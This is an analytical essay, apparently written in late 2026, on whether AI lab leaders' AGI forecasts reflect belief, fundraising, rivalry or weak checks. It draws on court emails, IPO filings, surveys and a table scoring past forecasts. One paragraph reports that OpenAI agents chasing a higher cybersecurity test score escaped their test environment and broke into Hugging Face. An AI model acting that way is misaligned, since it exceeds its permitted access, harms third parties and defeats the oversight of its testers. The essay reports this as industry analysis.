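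The published correspondence ends in the spring of 2019, apart from a few messages from 2022, so it can't show what anyone privately thought of the dates given in 2026. Lawyers and OpenAI also chose the messages to settle an argument about charity and control. This helps in one way, because neither side had much reason to favor messages that predicted general AI soon. But it also means that neither side looked for messages in which a founder admitted to doubts.

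*When AI builds itself*, a paper Anthropic published in June 2026, is the closest recent equivalent to the internal documents that came out in court. It quotes employees' internal discussions, with their permission. One employee wrote that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", because the AI is better and faster. Anthropic chose the quotations, so they are weaker evidence than the court documents. But the company also warned in the paper that its most striking figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

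The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not rule on whether OpenAI founders Altman and Brockman had deceived him. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to reject his claims because he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

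### What people gave up

Some of OpenAI's first researchers could have earned much more elsewhere. In an email of 21 February 2016, Brockman listed the founding team's pay as $275,000 a year plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. One member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab. Turning down that much money shows that they valued something else about OpenAI, but it could have been the freedom to publish or the chance to work with Sutskever rather than a belief that general AI was near.

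Altman told Musk in October 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. If that was true, he was not promoting AGI to raise the value of his own shares. He still had a great deal to gain, because leading a successful lab brings influence and fame.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, was willing to give up more than either. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take the shares. He now works for a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. He almost certainly expects AGI soon, but his case is weak evidence of what the executives who stayed believe,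 because people who make such sacrifices mostly leave.

Companies have also delayed their own work for safety reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, The Rundown AI reports. A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

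These decisions went beyond statements, because a lab in a close race loses customers when it holds back a model. The losses were limited, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after it reported the training pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Caution can also benefit a lab financially. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both labs as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. A second break-in shortly before a share offering could have cost OpenAI far more than a missed release.

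A delayed release is also evidence that a company thinks a particular model is dangerous, rather than that it thinks general AI is near. A carmaker that holds back a car with bad brakes believes the car is dangerous, but we can't infer from this what it expects cars to do in 2028. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its safety staff take deceptive models seriously, but weak evidence of when anyone expects general AI to arrive.

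### Calls for a slowdown, and two share offerings

Critics find the companies' conduct in June 2026 the hardest to reconcile with sincerity. On 1 June Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026). On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI might soon design its own successors. OpenAI filed on 8 June, as Turner (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic File for IPOs in the Same Week*. That day OpenAI's chief executive and its chief scientist published a plan that called for an international organisation able to slow AI development. Both companies also released their most powerful models yet within the same fortnight, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

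OpenAI's plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), called for the world to be able to slow frontier development "when needed". But it also listed OpenAI's three main goals as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy, and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

Critics called the warnings "fear-mongering" or a calculated move to win over investors, according to Daily Sabah. It also reported that OpenAI had predicted AI would be designing its own successors by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki had written only that AI systems might by then be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) said the pledges had resurfaced at a convenient moment, with both companies raising capital and releasing new models every four to six weeks. But it also noted that OpenAI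 had been calling for an international authority since 2023. That proposal is three years older than the share offering, so it can't have been written for it, even if OpenAI timed its repetition to suit the offering.

Anthropic answers that if one lab paused alone, another would take the lead and development would continue. In its June paper, it said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would require several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Altman and Pachocki similarly wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. They added that researchers would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, so they saw building the automated researcher as part of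 making AI safe. Governments have not helped the labs slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury replied "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

The labs' position is at least coherent. A leader who thinks, like many of the researchers Sun interviewed, that somebody will build AGI regardless might well keep building, raise money and call for a slowdown that applies to everyone. Altman made the core of this argument to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI had investors, products or a name, so he didn't invent it to excuse a share offering, though it has always supported what he wanted to do.

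The labs' calls for a slowdown also don't show that they believe AGI is near. An offer to stop if everyone else verifiably stops doesn't commit a lab to anything while nobody can verify that the others have stopped, so a lab that privately thought AGI was remote could make the same offer just as safely. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open. Its offer would be much stronger evidence of belief if it named its own trigger and let inspectors into its data centres before its rivals agreed to do the same.

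Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause by itself in some circumstances. The Star reported that its revised policy separates what the company will refuse to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding on its own. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the change and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Fortune reported on the day the statement appeared that Anthropic had priced its shares at $83, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

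The charge of recklessness has force only if the danger is real. A company that warned of self-improving AI without expecting it would instead be guilty of false advertising. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause may even be evidence that it believes what it says. Such a promise is easy to maintain if a company never expects to have to act on it, but becomes harder as the conditions for pausing approach. Anthropic had other reasons to drop the promise, including that rivals had made no equivalent one, but a lab that thought AGI was decades away could have left it in place and kept getting credit for it.

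### How sincere people exaggerate

The court documents also show how OpenAI's founders decided what to say publicly. On 22 November 2015 Musk told Brockman that the new lab should announce much more than $100 million in funding "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. On 8 December he wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" once AGI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

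All of these men apparently expected AGI and feared what DeepMind would do with it. They still adjusted a number, an opening paragraph and the meaning of the company's name based on how recruits and the public would react. If Altman privately gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2028, he can tell one audience that it could arrive by 2028 and another that it is very close without lying to either. Evidence that he believes in AGI doesn't show how likely he thinks it is by that date.

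A speaker can be sincere and still be engaged in motivated reasoning, because people who reason this way believe their own conclusions. Sutskever and Brockman described doing this in a September 2017 letter. They wrote that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms without pressing him about who would control AGI, because they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They caught the mistake before making a final commitment, and the sums involved were tiny by the standards of 2026. Lab leaders now judge the evidence about timelines when hundreds of billions of dollars depend on the answer, and their private letters from these years have not become public.

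## Whether the claims follow money, rivalry or freedom from checks

People who sincerely expect AGI can still let their circumstances affect how soon they say it will come and how often they say so. Comparing speakers in different circumstances may reveal this. For example, if the need for investment makes leaders bolder, those at labs with a rich parent company should sound more restrained than those at labs that have to keep raising money. The table shows what each of the five explanations predicts for four comparisons.

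| Explanation | Labs with a rich parent or with outside investors | American or Chinese labs | Share-offering filings or essays | Lab staff or academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outside checks | Bolder with a rich parent | Bolder where fewer outsiders can test or punish a lab | Much more modest in filings | Labs bolder, because reviewers restrain academics |
| Raising money | Bolder with outside investors | Bolder where labs seek the largest sums | As bold in filings as the law allows | Bolder among people who own shares |
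| Attracting believers | Depends on the founders, not the funding | Bolder where labs recruited people to build AGI | Same belief in both | Staff differ from academics on their first day |
| Rivals and governments | Little difference, since both kinds compete | Bolder where the race is closest | Bolder in interviews, which rivals answer | Leaders bolder than their own staff |
| Reporting what they see | Little difference if the models are equally good | Bolder where the models are strongest | Same expectation in both | Gap closes when outsiders see the same evidence |

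The explanations differ most in their predictions about how funding affects a lab's claims. The few-checks view predicts bolder claims from labs with a rich parent company, while the fundraising view predicts bolder claims from labs without one. The explanations differ little in their predictions about American and Chinese labs. American labs have stronger models, seek more money and face less state oversight, so all five explanations can predict that they make bolder claims.

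### A rich parent or outside investors

Google can pay for DeepMind's next model from its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors to pay for theirs. The next table pairs statements from roughly the same dates. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made his statement on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

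| Period | Google and DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Pichai: AGI slightly after 2030 | Amodei: AI better than nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Legg: minimal AGI in about two years; Hassabis: AGI in five to ten | Amodei: powerful AI in perhaps one to two years |
| April and May 2026 | Hassabis: AGI very likely within five years | Clark: more than a 60 percent chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 |
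| September and October 2026 | Legg: too early to declare AGI; Hassabis: two to three years | Brockman: OpenAI has reached AGI |

In each period, someone at OpenAI or Anthropic made a bolder claim than Google's leaders did. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive in 2027 or 2028, at least three years before the 2031 to 2036 range Hassabis gave for AGI. This fits the view that the claims follow fundraising and counts against the view that they follow freedom from checks.

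But the gap narrowed quickly. By October Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, about a year later than the dates Amodei had given in January. Google was still paying for DeepMind and Anthropic still needed investors, so the difference in funding can't explain why Hassabis changed his forecast. New evidence or pressure from rivals could.

Different definitions of AGI explain part of the original gap. Legg and Hassabis work at the same lab with the same funding, yet their predicted dates that winter were as far apart as those of Hassabis and Amodei, largely because Legg's "minimal AGI" is a lower threshold than Hassabis's.

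A lab with a rich parent company can still face outside checks. Alphabet, which owns Google, has been publicly traded since 2004, and Pichai answers shareholders' questions every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when their leaders made most of these claims. Pichai may therefore have been cautious because he had more legal exposure than Altman, rather than because he had less need for money. If so, the comparison would support the view that the claims follow freedom from checks.

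Meta is a poor fit for the view that companies make these claims to raise money. It funded its own AI work throughout, but its leaders said little about AGI for a decade and then began making bold claims in 2024. Musk's xAI doesn't belong with either the labs that rely on investors or those with a rich parent company, because it raised money from investors until SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in 2026.

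That leaves four clear cases, with DeepMind and Meta on one side and the investor-funded OpenAI and Anthropic on the other. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic clearly made the boldest claims, a random ranking would put them in the top two places one time in six. With so few labs, this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Changes within a single lab are a little more informative, because its founders and their definitions mostly stay the same. DeepMind depended on investors until Google bought it in 2014. If the need for money had shortened Legg's timeline, we would expect him to have given a later date after the purchase, but the date by which he gave AGI even odds moved by only about a year between 2011 and 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, moved from donors to investors in 2019. Its leaders immediately offered investors the prospect of AGI but gave no near date in public for another five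 years. A need for money was therefore not enough to produce near dates, although it may have encouraged them once the models had improved.

### Chinese labs

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, toured China's leading labs in 2026. Shao interviewed him about the trip in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*. Lambert described the labs as fast followers that try to build the best or cheapest version of a new kind of model once an American company has shown that it works. The labs' researchers told him that their job was to make the models excellent. He contrasted this with OpenAI, which he thinks has repeatedly changed how people think about AI with one blog post and one chart.

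Lambert traced the difference partly to education. University leaders told him that they wanted Chinese researchers to take more risks, while some industry leaders said privately that the school system rewarded memorisation too heavily for that. He admitted that the contrast was oversimplified. Shao also resisted it, pointing out that many of the young founders she meets are confident and individualistic.

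A fast follower has less use for a grand forecast because it can point investors and staff to the rival's model it wants to match, whereas a lab that wants to be first has to describe something that doesn't exist yet. But Lambert was studying how the labs work, not how their leaders talk about AGI. Two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on his meetings, sometimes along with the researchers' managers. Chinese companies were eager to impress Western visitors, he said, so researchers had good reason to sound practical and unthreatening.

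The leaders of Chinese labs talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and might be two, five or ten years away, but would come in our lifetimes. He said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon, because its problem was a ban on exports of advanced chips to China rather than a lack of funds. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal. In the same speech, he said Alibaba would add to its plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure.

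DeepSeek comes close to the kind of lab that the few-checks view describes. A hedge fund that Liang also founded paid for it, and he didn't need to please investors. He chose AGI as the goal, as that view predicts, but gave an eight-year range for its arrival. Wu runs a listed company with shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, and he made the bolder claim when he had a large spending plan to justify. Both cases fit the fundraising view, but they involve only two men who spoke more than a year apart, and AI improved a great deal in between.

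American leaders have still given nearer and more specific dates than Liang or Wu did. There are at least three possible causes.

Limited computing power is the most straightforward explanation. Shao said the smaller Chinese labs have 100 to 200 people, little money and few chips. A lab that can't afford the largest training runs will struggle to persuade anyone that it will build AGI first. Its leaders may also sincerely expect AGI later if they judge by their own models.

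State oversight may discourage alarming forecasts. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. The rules apply to models' output and not to executives' predictions, but an executive who needs officials' approval has a reason not to worry them. Even so, Liang and Wu both named AGI as a goal.

Open release, the third possible cause, lets outsiders examine the work. Many Chinese labs release their models for public download, along with papers on how they built them. Lambert said that other labs tried DeepSeek's new methods and sometimes reported that one didn't improve their own models. This is close to the organic evaluation that Koch and Peterson described, in which researchers judge an idea by trying to use it. A lab will find it harder to exaggerate what its model does if rivals can inspect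 the model. But rivals, like customers, can test only existing models, so open release should affect claims about present abilities more than forecasts.

All three causes would make Chinese labs more modest about AGI, and they often occur together. To separate them, a researcher would need to find a Chinese lab with plenty of chips, or an American lab that has few chips and also releases its models openly, and count their leaders' statements about AGI. The few statements by Chinese lab leaders can't show which cause matters.

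### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

An initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, is the nearest thing to a test of how an outside check affects its claims. Before such an offering in the United States, the company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers can sue if the statement misleads them about something important or omits it, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

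OpenAI has no public filing to compare yet. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially in June, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that in September it ruled out selling shares that year. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October and amended it a week later. The table compares some of the filing's wording with what Anthropic and its leaders had said elsewhere.

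| Subject | Essays and interviews | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of Anthropic's code | More than 80 percent (June 2026) | "a large and growing share" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | More than a 60 percent chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 (Clark) | "may imminently meet" Anthropic's own definition of dramatic acceleration |
| Danger to humanity | 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys it (Amodei) | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
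| Swarms of AI agents | Able to take over the whole internet in six to 12 months (Amodei) | Could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" |

Fortune (2026) took the 80 percent figure from Anthropic's June paper. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported Amodei's September warning about swarms alongside the filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the filing's wording on code and on danger to humanity, as well as Amodei's estimate.

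The largest change is that these passages of the filing are less precise. Anthropic's leaders gave probabilities, percentages and deadlines in essays and interviews, while the company wrote "may", "could" and "growing" in the filing. Readers can check in December 2028 whether an AI model has fully trained its successor, but they will have no way to disprove a claim that AI could pose a catastrophic risk.

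Anthropic still wrote in its amendment of 2 November, however, that its own estimates suggested it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. Rijo (2026) noticed this addition in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It put a claim about near and rapid progress in the document where a false statement could do the company the most harm. Anthropic also wrote that it might not recognise a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", which Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, ridiculed as evasive. But an honest company could well be this unsure, since the METR staff who examined Anthropic's evidence in October found much of it hard to interpret.

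If labs make bold claims because they face few checks, a lab would be expected to make much more modest claims when it is legally liable for them. Under that liability, Anthropic gave fewer numbers and dates but kept the underlying claim, which fits sincere belief better than invention.

Investors can sue a company that promises too much or hides a danger, though they will rarely have grounds to sue one that warned them too strongly. Wang (2026) notes in a report on SpaceX that companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to list rapid AI progress as a risk even if they thought it unlikely. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with very little consequence until it had to do so in a prospectus. The legal protection weakens this argument, since a warning may do the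 company less harm in a prospectus than anywhere else, although it can still frighten buyers and lower the share price.

The length of the warnings is an even weaker sign of belief. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. But Meta sold its first shares in 2012, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum, which had no need to discuss human extinction, used 50,400 words.

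Reporters found Anthropic's warnings astonishing, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger to sound normal. The reporters were comparing the warnings with those of other companies, which were milder, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with the stronger statements Anthropic's leaders had already made. His comparison is the right one for judging how liability affects what a company says, because both sets of statements come from the same company.

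Mowshowitz also reads the business plan as centred on "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This fits the fundraising view, because Anthropic is offering investors a share in the same development that it lists as a risk. It also fits the rivalry view. Anthropic has described the same prospect to the public as well as to investors. In June it warned that people could lose control of AI able to build its own successors.

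The filing also contains grand language. In a letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", Ortutay reports. The law doesn't discourage such a sentence, because no court could find it false. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing "advanced AI" responsibly, a much vaguer term than the "powerful AI" that Amodei defines in his essays. The company took this wording from its certificate of incorporation, so legal pressure didn't cause the change of term.

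SpaceX is the only other case, and its main business is not AI. In an early version of its filing, it warned that its plans for data centres in space relied on unproven technology and might never be profitable, which Wang called far more cautious than Musk's public statements. Yet SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published in May, put the company's possible market at $28.5 trillion, 93 percent of it in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). SpaceX could make both statements in one offering because a company can estimate the size of a possible market without promising to win any of it.

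These two filings suggest that legal liability makes companies avoid statements that someone could later prove wrong. That is only partly an improvement, because a forecast with a date and a probability is more useful than a warning that something may happen. But some of the difference in wording comes from the kind of document rather than the threat of lawsuits, since lawyers helped to write the filings and individuals wrote the essays. OpenAI's filing, when it appears, will be a valuable third case, because Altman and Brockman have made bolder claims about AGI than Amodei has.

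### Academics and lab staff

People who think the labs exaggerate often cite the March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, and 77 percent prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

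*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites the 76 percent as evidence for its title. But the question didn't mention a date, and even someone who thinks scaling will succeed may expect it to take thirty years. With this many respondents, random sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way, so the question's wording is a much larger problem than the sample size.

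The meaning of "current AI approaches" has also changed since the survey. Labs have since made much of their progress by combining larger models with heavy use of reinforcement learning. A respondent who doubted that larger models alone would be enough could say that the labs needed another method, while a lab researcher could say that they scaled up a method they already had. The 76 percent figure isn't enough to resolve that disagreement, and it is even weaker evidence of how the same people would answer today.

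The survey by Grace and colleagues gives reason for caution about the gap between labs and academics, because its forecasts changed greatly with small changes in wording. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They are 69 years apart, which is more than three times the gap between the survey's forecast and those of the lab leaders.

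The other reason is that researchers' opinions can move fast. In 2023, their forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. This shift fits the view that labs report what they see, which predicts that researchers outside the leading labs would shorten their timelines later because they had not yet seen the evidence. The survey also doesn't isolate academics, because it covered people who publish at the main AI conferences, many of whom work in industry.

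Fear of reviewers is a poor explanation for the late dates in that survey. Grace and colleagues didn't publish names with the answers, so a professor could predict AGI in 2028 without risking their reputation. Professional disapproval may keep academics from making bold claims in public, but it would affect their survey answers only if it also shaped their private beliefs.

Salvaggio suggests selection instead, since few students train for a career they consider impossible. Selection also affects academics. A doctoral student who expects AGI in three years has a strong reason to leave for a lab, so doubters will make up a larger share of those who become professors than of the students who started with them.

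The interviews by Field and colleagues are a fairer comparison, because the same interviewers spoke to both groups. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth scenarios. But 20 of the 25 people interviewed called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many academics must have shared that concern. Twenty-five people are too few to measure the difference, and one round of interviews can't show what caused it.

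To separate the causes, researchers would have to question the same people several times. The table shows how this could work, with invented numbers.

| Illustrative group | When asked | Even chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | January | 2045 |
| New lab recruits | January, on their first day | 2035 |
| The same academics | A year later | 2042 |
| The same recruits | A year later | 2030 |

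Before they have seen anything inside the lab, the recruits expect general AI ten years earlier than the academics do, and selection accounts for that difference. Over the next year, the recruits' forecast moves five years earlier. The academics' forecast moves three years earlier on public evidence alone, so working at the lab accounts for only the other two years of the recruits' shift.

Those two years could reflect what the recruits learned from unreleased models, but they could also reflect the influence of new colleagues or the shares in the recruits' pay. Asking people again after they had left and sold their shares would help separate these explanations. If their timelines grew longer, the shares or the colleagues had probably been shortening them, but if their timelines stayed short, the evidence they had seen would be the better explanation.

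Hinton, Kokotajlo and Christiano all left labs and still expect very powerful AI soon. Their forecasts evidently don't depend on a lab salary, but two of them are known mainly for leaving to warn people, and the third returned to oversee safety at a lab. Someone who left because she no longer believed AGI was near would have much less reason to give interviews about it.

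## How much weight an interested party's forecast deserves

A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it. A surgeon who earns a fee from every operation may still recommend one to a patient who needs it. The advice is worthless only if the surgeon would give it to healthy patients too. Lab leaders have several motives for saying that AGI is near, so a listener should ask how likely they would be to say it if AGI were far away.

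### What a biased statement is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how much more probable a statement is if its content is true than if it is false, and a listener multiplies her odds by it:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a listener gives AGI within five years a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a lab would predict this 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. She thinks a well-informed expert with nothing to gain would predict it 70 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false.

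| Illustrative statement | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab says "near" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Expert says "near" | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 47% |
| Lab says "not near" | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Expert says "not near" | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 9% |

When the lab says that AGI is near, her estimate rises by only three points, because she expected the lab to say so whether or not it was true. The lab could change her estimate a lot only by saying that AGI is not near, and that would change it even more than if the expert said the same thing.

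A lab's forecast that AGI is near would be evidence that AGI is far away only if labs were more likely to make that forecast when it was false than when it was true. People who dismiss the forecast as marketing sometimes treat it as such evidence. A struggling lab might say AGI is near to hide a lack of progress, but a successful lab would have the same motives to say so and better results to show.

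Most of the argument about motives is about the 80 percent chance that the lab would say "near" even if that were false. If that chance were only 40 percent, the lab's statement would raise her estimate to 37 percent. Evidence that lab leaders are sincere helps less than one might expect, because a sincere person who reasons in a self-serving way will also say "near" when it is false.

A change in a forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. If a leader's dates are always two years too early, comparing his new date with his old one cancels out the bias. Hassabis's shift during 2026 is informative in this way if his incentives stayed about the same, but pressure from rivals grew.

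Real statements against interest are rarely as clear as the one in the example. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 fans took teasers from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had achieved AGI, and that Altman told them to lower their expectations by a factor of 100. He gave up some free publicity, but he also made OpenAI's next model less likely to disappoint, and he had written that same month that the company knew how to build AGI. Hassabis conceded more a year later, on stage with Amodei at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he kept to a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade and said that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. He thought AI still had trouble coming up with new questions or theories.

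### Ten forecasts by lab leaders

The percentages in the example are invented. Replacing them with real ones would require checking how often lab leaders' forecasts come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, points out that nobody can do this yet for AGI itself. But the leaders have also made smaller forecasts with dates. The table scores ten forecasts as of early December 2026. "Too vague" means that people who agreed about the facts could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

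| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Too vague |
| Amodei: AI better than nearly everyone at nearly everything | January 2025 | January 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic: powerful AI emerges | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei: AI might do most or all of software engineers' work | January 2026 | January 2027 | Open |
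| Altman: first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Altman: AI likely to produce novel insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Met |
| Altman: robots that do real-world tasks "may" arrive | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Too vague |
| Altman: an intern-level AI research assistant is "plausible" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account |
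| Zuckerberg: AI does "maybe half" of one project's development | April 2025 | April 2026 | Too vague |

Only three of the ten forecasts can be settled, which is far too few to estimate how reliable lab leaders are. They are also well-known forecasts rather than a random sample.

Amodei's coding forecast has had the most scrutiny. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that this hadn't happened. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, Claude began its answer by giving it an F.

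*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a more generous reading of the forecast, in which Amodei meant only his own company. Seven months after the forecast, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. It thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent when scripts that people run once and throw away were included.

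In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI still depended on which code was counted. Anthropic put it at more than 80 percent of merged code, and explained in a footnote that its leaders' figure of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code. A blogger at Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. His *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead says that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new code by then, and that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but was not far off.

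Redwood guessed that Amodei's "three to six" month forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true, which is two to three times the four-and-a-half-month midpoint. If his January 2025 forecast of AI that beats nearly everyone at nearly everything ran late by the same factor, it would come true between 2029 and 2035. One missed forecast is not enough to establish such a correction, but a listener with a longer record could correct the forecaster's dates instead of ignoring him.

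Altman's forecast about agents is hard to score for a different reason. He wrote only that the "first" agents "may" change companies' output in 2025, so it can be judged either a failure or a success. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, judged that it had failed outside programming, and described ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But the code merged per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025 after four flat years, so agents did change the output of at least one company.

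A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) described a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of supervision. That is a good, clear definition, which his January forecast lacked. But the January forecast gave a date, and this time he said only that such agents would come "eventually".

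Altman's forecast of novel insights in *The Gentle Singularity* also used an undefined term, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. That term's vagueness stopped mattering, because a disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture is a novel insight by any ordinary standard. Vagueness still matters for the forecast about robots, since factory robots were doing tasks in the real world decades ago. In the forecast quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), Zuckerberg doesn't say how to measure half of a project's development.

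In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had created an automated research intern on schedule (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company had defined the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it. Altman had called the goal only "plausible" in an October 2025 livestream (quoted in Ammon News, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). A system can also meet OpenAI's definition of an intern and still fail often. OpenAI's later figures show that its agents, working without help, completed fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

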